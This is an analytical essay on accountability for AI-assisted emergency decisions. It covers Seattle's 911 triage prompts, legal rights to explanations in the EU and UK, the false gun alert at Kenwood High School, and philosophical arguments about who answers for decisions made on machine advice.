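This problem is older than AI. In 2021, William Yurek's 13-year-old son called 911 twice in Seattle to get help for his father. Medics arrived but had to wait for a police escort, because their department had flagged the address as dangerous due to a previous tenant. Yurek died. KUOW's *Seattle settles lawsuit over 911 'blacklist'* reports that his family learned of the list of flagged addresses only by suing. The city agreed to pay them more than $1.8 million.

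### How the prompts came into use

The Seattle Times uncovered most of what the public knows about the prompts, beginning in June 2026 with Beekman's (2026) investigation, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. In 2019, the fire department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti that gave the company real 911 calls to use in developing its software. At first the department used the AI only to check completed calls, for example to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions.

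In the same year, a technology officer in the city government warned the department that experimenting with AI on medical calls carried equity risks. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but these "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that she warned in her memo of bias based on accents, disabilities and race. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, has since told councillors that the prompts respond to the caller's words and to "the pace, the tone, the tenor", and a stammer or an unfamiliar language can change all of these.

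The nurse line opened in 2022. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), runs it from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send an Uber to take the patient to a clinic, or order an ambulance. The department switched on the live prompts in December 2023 to help dispatchers choose calls for the nurse line more consistently. When the software classifies a call as suitable, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen.

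A caller who accepts that message and goes through the nurse line may still get the same ambulance, but without any limit on the wait. AMR normally faces penalties if its ambulances arrive late, but the city exempted ambulances that a nurse orders and doesn't track how long they take. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that most callers sent to the nurse line still travel to hospital by ambulance.

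Some information about the department's work with Corti was public. The Urbanist, a local news site, listed Corti among the fire department's AI pilots, and the company advertised its work in Seattle to attract other customers, though callers were unlikely to see a supplier's publicity. The department's website had no notice about the AI, and the department confirmed the lack of disclosure only in late May 2026, two months after the newspaper began asking.

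Seattle also has an ordinance that requires a review of technology that observes or analyses people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The AI, which analyses callers' speech, never had this review. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022), written for the City Auditor, did cover the department's older dispatch software, which recommends which vehicles to send. It is hard to see why that software needed this scrutiny and the AI did not.

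### What the department measured

In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026. Neither number shows whether the right callers were sent there, since a tool that picked callers at random could also have raised the total.

The prompts were supposed to make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that they had not. A caller's chance of getting an ambulance directly probably still depends partly on who answers. Even so, Sayre said the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and wanted to use it for more serious calls.

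That verdict was generous, given that the tool had missed its stated aim. The department also told the newspaper that it had no metrics to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. The City of Seattle's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* promises "ongoing evaluation of system accuracy" that is auditable as far as possible. The department has not published any such evaluation of the prompts, if it has done one.

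### The department's defence

The department's main answer is that a trained dispatcher makes every decision. The prompts are advisory, and dispatchers who ignore them face no penalty. The lack of a penalty is a safeguard, because a dispatcher who expected criticism for each override would have a reason to accept bad advice. The department has also limited the live prompts to the nurse line, which it describes as a conservative approach.

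The nurse line has a good purpose, because sending fewer ambulances to minor cases leaves more for heart attacks. "We only have so many units to go out the door," Scoggins told the council. Patients who benefit will never know that they did, but newspapers may report on a patient who waits too long on the nurse line.

But the defence doesn't help a caller who wants to know whether AI affected their case. If the prompts caused the entire 32% rise in calls sent to the nurse line, about one in four diverted callers (32 of every 132) would not have been diverted without them. The share could be lower, because dispatchers might have used the nurse line more anyway. Still, if the department credits the prompts with changing what dispatchers do, it can't also treat them as a detail that callers don't need to know.

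### A death before the prompts began

Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 in 2022, and the department transferred her to the nurse line. She called back several times and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. EMS1 reported that when it arrived in the middle of the night, she wasn't answering her phone, and it left without her. She was found dead in her bedroom weeks later.

The live prompts began in December 2023, so they can't have contributed to her death. The wait may not have contributed either. The city and AMR denied the claims in her estate's lawsuit, partly because nobody knows exactly when she died.

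Some summaries don't make clear that the death came before the AI. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that says the AI contributed to delays and "at least one wrongful death lawsuit". GeekWire gives both dates but doesn't point out their order. A bereaved family who relied on a summary like the OECD's could spend months asking about software that played no part, when they should be asking why nobody was tracking the ambulance.

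Hogan's case is still relevant to the prompts because the relaxed rules that allowed her wait remain in force, and the AI now helps decide whom they apply to. AMR settled the lawsuit in the summer of 2026, before trial and on confidential terms, according to Beekman in *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman’s 10-hour ambulance wait*. The public may therefore not learn much more about what happened to her.

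### Where Seattle stands now

The city council's public safety committee questioned fire officials on 8 September 2026. Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the committee's chair, Bob Kettle, mainly wanted the city to track how long people wait for ambulances that nurses order. Officials estimated that about 9,000 calls had gone to the contractor, leaving the city with no data on what happened to them next. One presenter said of a diverted call, "It's gone," according to Steen (2026) in *Gun violence “crisis” prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant*.

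Councillors asked for tracking data in the next contract, but AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Any change before the next contract needs the company's agreement, and Scoggins said the city had not yet asked for that agreement.

Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI. The researchers can use the department's own records to compare prompts with dispatchers' decisions. They will probably need records from AMR or the hospitals to find out whether diverted callers were harmed.

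The 2019 warning became public on 5 November, and experts called on the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete. As of early December, the department does not appear to have done so. It has promised to be open about its use of AI from now on, and the mayor's office is writing a public framework that will also cover AI uses the city has already approved.

### What European law lets people ask

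In the European Union, a caller would first turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22. These are decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect. Being denied an ambulance is surely significant, but it would be hard to show that the decision was "solely" automated if a dispatcher accepted the system's recommendation.

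The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that obstacle in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman, and the bank was unable to.

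Lawyers for a patient could argue that a dispatcher who follows a prompt draws strongly on it. They would need evidence of how often dispatchers follow prompts. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that the bank refused a loan almost every time the score was poor. A dispatcher who overrode only 12 of 400 prompts would look much like that bank, but a service whose dispatchers rejected 40% of prompts would have a good defence. The comparison is imperfect because an ambulance service usually controls both the software's use and the final decision, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. It remains uncertain how far the ruling extends to emergency calls.

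If the right applies, a second ruling clarifies what the explanation must contain. In February 2025 the same court decided a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a woman a contract worth €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

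An ambulance service could meet that standard in the fictional call by giving the counterfactuals that its expert has already worked out.

The man's wife might have no right to an explanation of a decision about him, because the GDPR protects only living people and leaves each country to decide whether to protect the data of the dead. Denmark does so for ten years after death, but many countries don't. In those countries she could still ask for data about herself, such as the recording of her own voice.

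Article 86 of the EU's AI Act suits a dispatcher's decision better because it doesn't contain the word "solely". It applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, including those that evaluate emergency calls. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, so Seattle could not have stayed silent under this rule.

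A service could still argue that the dispatcher had already chosen the nurse line, so the decision wasn't based on the prompt. Article 86 also works poorly when the software displays nothing, because there may be no output that anyone based a decision on. It gives the right to the person "subject to" the decision and doesn't mention relatives. Probably nobody will be able to use it against a dispatch system before December 2027, when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to new systems.

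### What a family in England could use

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 86. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22, and the new provisions are in force. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". People affected by a significant decision of that kind must be able to get information about it, ask for human intervention and contest it.

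The fictional dispatcher was probably meaningfully involved, because they listened to the call, formed a plan and could have rejected the prompt. A service whose dispatchers clicked "accept" within half a second on every call would find it harder to show this. This is awkward for families, because a dispatcher's careful note of their own thinking is also evidence that the family has no right to an explanation under these rules.

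The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, wrote *What goes into an explanation?* with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance advises that transparency duties still apply when a person makes the final decision, and that the organisation should consider telling people what the AI system recommended and how that informed the decision. But the guidance isn't law, and British data protection law covers only living people.

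The man's wife would do better with four older routes that have nothing to do with AI.

| Route | What she could get | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| NHS duty of candour | A true account of the facts that the ambulance trust knows, and an apology | The trust must first recognise that an incident in its care, and not just the illness, appears to have led to the death |
| Access to Health Records Act 1990 | Her husband's health records, if she represents his estate or may have a claim arising from his death | The prompt may be in the supplier's log and not in the health record |
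| Inquest | Documents that the coroner discloses, and a chance to question witnesses | The coroner may not know that there is a system log to ask for |
| Freedom of Information Act 2000 | General documents, such as test results and the threshold | The trust may withhold commercially sensitive material if the public interest favours secrecy |

The duty of candour is the most useful because it doesn't depend on her knowing what to ask. A trust that knew about the prompt couldn't honestly leave it out of an account of the facts. But the trust has to look for the prompt first, and a manager who reads only the poor version of the dispatcher's entry wouldn't learn about it.

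### People stopped or excluded by the police

People who are detained have some right to be told why on the spot. In England and Wales, officers must tell a person why they are arresting them, and must give the grounds before most searches. But an officer who acts on a facial recognition match could truthfully say "you look like a man wanted for robbery" without mentioning the match.

A person who later requests their data may still not get an explanation. The part of British data protection law that covers policing gives people a right of access to their data, but this doesn't include information about the logic of a decision. The police can also hold back data if releasing it would prejudice an investigation. This is reasonable, since a suspect shouldn't be able to discover which cameras are being used to find him. The justification is weaker once the case is over, and a person wrongly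 stopped because of a bad match should then be able to find out about it.

The Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters had a different difficulty, because West Midlands Police made false claims about the fans as a group, and the invented match wasn't about any individual. A supporter who asked for his personal data would probably have received nothing about either. The supporters learned of Copilot's role only because MPs kept asking. When AI affects a decision about a group, the people in it have to rely on someone with the power to demand documents.

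### A letter to the family

The ICO and the Turing Institute describe six types of explanation, which an organisation can combine to suit the person receiving it:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- **Responsibility:** who was involved, and whom to ask for a human review.
- **Data:** what information the system used, and how.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
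- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate and reliable.
- **Impact:** how it considered and monitored the system's effects on people.

For the fictional call, suppose that the service has finished its tests and has found that 40 of a sample of 400 prompts were wrong. It could write to the man's wife:

> We are very sorry that your husband died after we sent your call to our nurse line. A computer program monitoring the call suggested the nurse line. Our dispatcher had been about to send a non-emergency ambulance but accepted the suggestion instead. We are responsible for that decision. The program worked from a typed version of the call. It would not have suggested the nurse line if your husband had been unable to finish a sentence or had had chest pain. You told us that he was sweating, which can be a sign of a heart attack, but the program gave this almost no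 weight. You gave us the right information, and it was our job to act on it. Nine days earlier, we had changed a setting so that the program would suggest the nurse line more often, because we wanted to send fewer ambulances. With the old setting, it would not have made this suggestion. We checked 400 of its suggestions and found that 40 were wrong. We have not yet tested whether it works equally well for people with different accents, and we were not checking what happened to callers after we transferred them. We have gone back to the old setting while we investigate. We do not know whether an ambulance would have saved your husband. Our patient safety lead, who had no part in the decision, can go through the recording and our records with you.

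The letter is uncomfortable for the service, and its lawyers would probably want to remove the sentences about the setting. The family needs those sentences most, because without them the letter would make a management decision look like one dispatcher's mistake. In England and Wales, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, so fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to leave out the first sentence.

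The counterfactual "It would not have made the suggestion if he had had chest pain" is accurate, but a widow could read it as meaning that she gave the wrong answer, so the letter also tells her that she gave the right information. A person should tell her all this in conversation before she gets the letter.

The letter omits the score, the threshold and the model version, which belong in the evidence to the coroner. In it, the service admits that it hasn't tested for fairness, because a vague promise that "we take bias seriously" would give her no information about her husband's call.

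### What a service can reasonably withhold

The service has good reason to check who is asking, because a patient may have told the dispatcher about drug use or an illness he had hidden from his family, and a duty of confidence can continue after death. The service can leave such details out and still explain what the software did. It can also leave out the dispatcher's name, since the ICO's guidance doesn't require an organisation to name a particular member of staff as the contact for a review.

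Trade secrets justify much less secrecy. A supplier may have a legitimate interest in protecting its model's design, but a service's use of the model is hardly secret if the supplier advertises it. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much to disclose. An ambulance service could agree to the same arrangement in its contract with the supplier. A sentence about what would have changed the prompt would also give competitors almost no useful information.

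A better objection is that callers might exploit what they learn. If people know that chest pain prevents a referral to the nurse line, some will claim to have it. But many people already know that chest pain brings an ambulance, and a service could explain an individual case to a family without publishing a list of the answers that lead the model to give a call higher priority.

Delay is the strongest reason for not telling callers about the AI system at the start of a call. A recorded notice of four or five seconds would delay help for every cardiac arrest, and the caller couldn't do anything useful with the information. ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance blog, argues that callers in a crisis can't give real consent, so the service should inform the public before it starts using the system. That argument is correct, though incomplete. Seattle could have informed the public through a web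 page and a public council meeting without delaying any calls.

General notice, however, doesn't tell a particular caller that AI influenced their own call. A good time to tell them is when the dispatcher accepts a prompt for the nurse line, because the dispatcher has already judged that the patient can wait. They could say, "Our software suggests the nurse line and I agree. Is anything else worrying you?" This takes about five seconds. It would probably lead some people with minor problems to insist on an ambulance, so a service should measure how many before requiring it on every call. But in the fictional call, it would have given the man's wife a chance to mention the sweating again.

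## Who answers for a decision made on machine advice

In its letter to the widow in the fictional case, the ambulance service accepts responsibility for sending her call to the nurse line. It could have blamed the dispatcher, who clicked "accept", or the supplier, whose model gave the sweating almost no weight. Each of the three could argue that another should answer for the decision, and some philosophers suspect that nobody can answer for decisions like this.

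A false gun alert at an American school is a good test of these arguments, because armed police came even though officials had caught the machine's mistake within two minutes.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County, Maryland, uses software from Omnilert to search school camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025 the software raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was outside Kenwood High School with a bag of Doritos after football practice. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police. Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026) describes what Omnilert's staff did.

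| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19:04 | Omnilert issues the alert, after its monitoring staff have looked at the image and passed it on |
| 19:05–19:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 19:17 | The principal reports the original alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
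| 19:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Neither Allen nor the three friends with him had a gun. Allen told WMAR that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). He and his friends are suing, and allege that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them.

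Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the cancellation had failed. According to The Banner, 15 people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The district's rules left the decision to its central safety staff, and principals received alerts only to keep them informed. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

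The police department's representative helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before its officers arrived, so the department had the information that would have stopped the response. The people who sent the officers apparently did not have that information.

### Blaming the last person in the chain

The simplest rule is that whoever makes the final choice answers for it. This gives that person a reason to check the advice and makes it clear whom to question. It is also convenient for everyone else involved, because they don't have to answer for the decision. Seattle's fire department relies on a version of this rule when it says that a trained dispatcher makes every decision.

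It is hard to say who made the final decision at Kenwood. The principal relied on the alert, the resource officer relied on the principal, and the arriving officers relied on a report that by then contained no mention of software. The arriving officers still have to answer for what they did at the scene. The alert concerned an object in one boy's hand, so they need to explain why they had grounds to search his friends. *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, cites the complaint's claim that the resource officer forwarded a screenshot to the police. How reasonable it was for the arriving officers to believe there was a gun depends partly on whether they saw that screenshot beforehand and how clear it was.

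The principal also had a choice. The procedure was to call the central safety office, and a call before 19:17 would probably have ended the matter. But the principal did not design the phone display or decide who got the alerts.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the risk of putting too much blame on a person who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC summarises it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made mistakes, but years of reliable automation had also given them little practice at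 flying by hand in such conditions.

The idea is a warning and doesn't settle who was at fault. If critics apply it too freely, it excuses anyone whose work involves a computer. It only partly fits the principal, because checking was possible and the rules required it. It fits the fictional dispatcher better, because the dispatcher saw only a score, without reasons, and didn't know that managers had just lowered the threshold.

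Some reviewing bodies can only examine individuals, which makes it more likely that people will be blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. The conduct investigation in the West Midlands can examine five people who worked for the police, but not Microsoft.

### The agency that bought the tool

An agency chooses the tool, sets it up, trains the staff and decides who receives its output. It is also the only party that can see the results of thousands of alerts.

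Those results should have made people in Baltimore County cautious. Matthews reports that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. If both figures hold for the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags led to a police call. The students say in their complaint that more than 99% of alerts were false. Matthews points out that the inspector general did not make that claim, because some alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

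The complaint also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. If scores that high were common, they can't have meant a 90% chance of a gun, since so few alerts needed the police. The district could have told every principal how rarely an alert turned out to be serious.

The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs, so the inspector general couldn't verify this. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems overstated, because a protocol existed and worked well for the first two minutes. But the district had not made sure that everyone who could call the police knew and followed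 it.

In the fictional case, the argument for holding the agency responsible is even stronger because its managers had lowered the threshold that triggered the prompt.

One objection to holding an agency responsible is that it can accept blame, pay damages out of public money, promise retraining and keep the same managers. The law also treats agencies unevenly. In England and Wales, an employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a family can sue the ambulance service without proving which manager was at fault. Under US federal civil rights law, a county isn't liable just because it employs the officer who broke the law. The claimant has to show that the county's own policy or custom caused the violation. It's also unfair to hold an agency responsible for a weakness that its supplier knew about and hid.

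### The company that sold it

Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the Kenwood alert a "false positive" but maintained that the system had responded as designed. On this view, the software did its job by finding something that looked like a gun and passing it to people for review. That is a fair reply to a claim that the software broke down, but not to a claim that the design was poor. Omnilert also supplied more than software, since its own staff looked at the image and forwarded it.

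The company faces the opposite complaint in Tennessee. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old girl and wounded other students. The school had Omnilert's system, which raised no alert before the shooting. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) describes the claims in a survivor's lawsuit:

- Omnilert designed the product defectively.
- It failed to warn schools that detection depends on lighting, distance and camera placement.
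- It misled buyers with promises such as "unparalleled reliability".
- System Integrations, the company that installed the system, was negligent in configuring and positioning the cameras.

Omnilert has said that the gunman was not close enough to the cameras. Courts have yet to decide either case.

Together the lawsuits show why one error is poor evidence of a defect. A detector that flags more objects will miss fewer guns but raise more false alarms, so any setting will eventually produce a mistake that somebody can sue over. A court would learn more by asking what error rates the company had disclosed, who chose the setting, and whether a better design was available at reasonable cost. On the last point, the phone display may be a bigger problem for Omnilert than the Doritos false alarm. Printing "CANCELLED" across the image itself would cost little and would not change how many guns the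 software finds.

The failure-to-warn claim matters to any agency that buys such tools. A vendor that explains its product's limits in writing passes part of the responsibility to the agency, which can then move a camera or decide not to buy. If the vendor doesn't explain them, the agency can't plan for them.

Special legal protections may complicate some claims. Kansas City Defender reports that Omnilert has a designation under the SAFETY Act, a US law that limits sellers' liability for claims arising from an act of terrorism. The designation is unlikely to help the company in a case about a snack mistaken for a gun, since no terrorism was involved. The European Union is expanding liability. Its new product liability rules, due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to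 produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn can leave nobody to hold responsible for what they do. In his account, we hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know what it will do and have enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, the operator answers if it behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so neither can predict it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

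The argument is weaker than it first appears for the tools in emergency services, because many of them don't learn while in use. Advice model 4.2 in the fictional call gives the same transcript the same score every time, until the supplier replaces it. Nobody could have predicted its score for that call, but the service could have predicted that some prompts would be wrong and measured how many. Similarly, a hospital can't predict which patient will react badly to a drug, but it still has to monitor reactions.

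People can also accept responsibility in advance. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reviews several ways to close the responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens, writing about automated weapons, proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree to answer for whatever the machine does. Some makers of self-driving cars have made a similar promise about accidents. Stahl suggested that machines themselves could be held "quasi-responsible", but that would be of little use at an inquest, because a model can't suffer a penalty, pay compensation or decide to do better.

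Matthias is right, though, that a rare error will sometimes kill someone even when the service has tested the tool properly, trained its staff and monitored the results. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in such a case, but someone can still owe the family an explanation and compensation, most obviously the service.

### Having people involved without having control

Another response to the gap is to insist on "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines the phrase more exactly by setting two conditions. The whole system, including the people in it, must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting or not acting. It must also be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understood what the system could do and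 accepted responsibility for it.

People were involved at every step at Kenwood, but the decision still failed the condition about reasons, because three officials had found an excellent reason not to send armed police and it didn't affect what happened next. The last people to become involved made the outcome worse by reviving an alert that others had correctly cancelled. So a service can't show that it has control by counting the people involved.

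The theory doesn't specify how well a person must understand the system, and an agency could nominally satisfy the tracing condition by writing a manager's name on a form. More human control can also lead to worse decisions if the machine is usually right. In Copenhagen, dispatchers kept full control and missed some cardiac arrests that the model had correctly flagged.

### Dividing it by knowledge and control

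The most defensible position is that each party answers for what it could know and change. In the fictional case, the division might look like this:

| Who | What they could know or control | What they should have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | The caller's words, the prompt on the screen and the next question | Why they asked nothing further about a sweating man of 58 |
| Ambulance service | The threshold, the training and what happened to earlier callers | Why it lowered the threshold without checking whether the prompts were safe |
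| Supplier | The training data, the tests and the design of the screen | Why sweating hardly affected the score, and why the screen gave no reasons |

Critics of shared responsibility fear that everyone will blame someone else. That happens easily if the parties divide a fixed amount of blame, since each can reduce its share by increasing another's. The danger is smaller if each party has its own duties. The supplier's failure to test for sweating doesn't excuse the service's failure to track its callers, and both can be fully at fault.

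The emergency service should answer to the family first, because it took the call and chose the AI supplier. The family shouldn't have to work out how responsibility is divided between the two. The service can then recover money from the supplier if their contract allows, which also gives it a reason to negotiate a good contract.

### How jurors and the public assign blame

Ordinary people may not divide responsibility so carefully. The best experiments concern doctors, and they suggest that a professional who rejects a machine's advice can face risk if that advice turns out to be right.

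Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed. For lung cancer, the figures were 65%, about 64% and about 79%. Agreeing with a mistaken AI therefore gave the radiologist little or no protection.

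Some participants also learned how often the AI's warnings were false. Knowing this reduced support for the patient from 73% to about 49% in the brain bleed case, and by much less in the cancer case. The result still supports giving a reviewing body the tool's false alarm rate along with the alert.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor's choice of treatment harmed a patient. Participants judged a doctor who followed an AI's recommendation of standard care more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, they did not judge a doctor more favourably for rejecting it and giving standard care instead. The results don't support the common fear that jurors will punish any doctor who takes unusual advice from an AI.

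These findings probably carry over best to a dispatcher who rejects a correct cardiac arrest alert, whose case closely resembles the radiologist's, but the numbers could still be quite different. A radiologist can look at a scan again, while a dispatcher has seconds and a frightened caller. The participants also read short written cases alone, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. An inquest usually has no jury and decides different questions from a civil trial. The radiology study is little help with Kenwood, where the harm came from acting on a false alarm.

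*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), an experiment by Awad, Levine and colleagues, comes closer to Elish's concern. The researchers asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one of them had made an error, participants mainly blamed that one. When both had, they blamed the machine less. A responder who makes a small mistake alongside a bad tool could expect similar treatment.

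### Explanations that move the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations could shift blame towards the machine. They build on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, in which we blame people in response to the reasons they acted on. A system that explains its output seems to have reasons, so people may treat it as something that can deserve blame. It may also appear more capable and deliberate than a system that offers no explanation. People may then overlook the developers, who chose how the system works.

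Lima and colleagues add that explanations can wrongly make the people affected seem to be in control. The sentence about chest pain in the letter to the fictional widow carries this risk. They suspect that some developers would exploit such effects to escape responsibility.

Lima and colleagues' argument is mainly theoretical. They cite experiments in which people blamed algorithms for harm, including bail decisions where an AI system received about as much blame as a human judge. Those experiments don't isolate the effect of adding an explanation, and Lima and colleagues don't claim that explanations alone make a system seem blameworthy. They still favour explainable systems, preferably ones that people can read directly, along with binding regulation of developers.

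Elish and Lima's group worry about different scapegoats, but in both cases the agency and the vendor escape attention. In practice, the explanation should say what people did or failed to do. Readers can see whom to question from "The supplier did not test how the program handled sweating, and we did not ask," whereas "The program gave the sweating almost no weight" encourages them to blame the program.

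### Blame for following and blame for refusing

Some emergency staff fear being blamed whether they ignore an AI system or follow it. *Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services*, by Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx, reports early findings from ten Dutch group sessions on an AI decision aid, with 40 participants in total. Some feared public pressure if the system had supplied information and "you have not done anything with it". Others worried about following its advice, which might be to send fewer vehicles. One participant said, "If I scale down and it is nevertheless serious, then it's my fault."

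These are expectations about a system that was still in development, so they don't show that any service has punished anyone. But the radiology experiment suggests that the fear of being blamed for ignoring a correct warning is realistic. That fear can make a dispatcher who doesn't trust the machine at all behave the same way as one with automation bias.

### What keeps somebody answerable

Five measures could help, though the evidence for them varies a good deal.

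Each tool should have a named senior manager who answers for its settings and results and has the power to switch it off. Without that power, the manager would take the blame for a tool they can't control. The list of people who may act on an alert should also be short. The inspector general recommended that the Baltimore County schools review how many people received their alerts. This advice rests on individual cases like Kenwood, and nobody appears to have tested it by experiment.

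Reviewers at Kenwood cancelled the alert in two minutes, which shows that trained people with clear authority can catch a machine's error quickly. The cancellation then has to reach everyone who received the alert. The Lawyers' Committee wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system and dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. Either step could have stopped the response at Kenwood. The Committee also proposes that designated reviewers must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That is sensible when someone is only rechecking the same image, but a teacher who sees a gun must be free to call the police at once.

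Time is harder to provide in a control room. If a dispatcher has no time to consider a prompt about the nurse line, the software should leave the call on its ordinary path without requiring an answer.

A service should promise not to punish a responder for rejecting machine advice in good faith, for reasons that made sense at the time, even if the advice was right. The promise should also cover reasonable decisions to follow the advice, but not lying or recklessness.

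The most encouraging evidence comes from aviation. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their mistakes in confidence and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*. This is strong evidence that protecting people makes them report mistakes, but it doesn't show that they make better decisions.

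There is less evidence about AI itself. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses in Shanghai who used an AI system to rank patients. Nurses who felt safe to question or override the system viewed using it more favourably (a standardised coefficient of 0.40, a moderately strong link). The survey can't show which caused which, and it didn't measure whether the nurses' overrides were correct.

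Contracts should require vendors to keep records, because investigators can't examine what nobody kept. At Kenwood, useful records would include the alert as it appeared on each phone and the times each person received and opened the cancellation. The contract should also require the vendor to hand over the logs within days, at no charge, and let its staff answer an investigator's questions. Agencies lose records too, as happened with the attendance logs.

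**Independent review.** Kenwood allows an unusually direct comparison because two reviews covered the same 19 minutes. The schools and the police reviewed themselves, published an accurate timeline and promised steps "to ensure all staff fully understand and follow established protocols". The inspector general later found that the phone display could hide a cancellation and that nobody could prove the training had taken place. The district responded that the inspector general's report affirmed its own account, although that account had made the problem look like staff who needed reminding of the protocols.

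In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents to find their causes rather than to assign liability, also identified the driver's inattention as the main cause. But it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, and criticised the company for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

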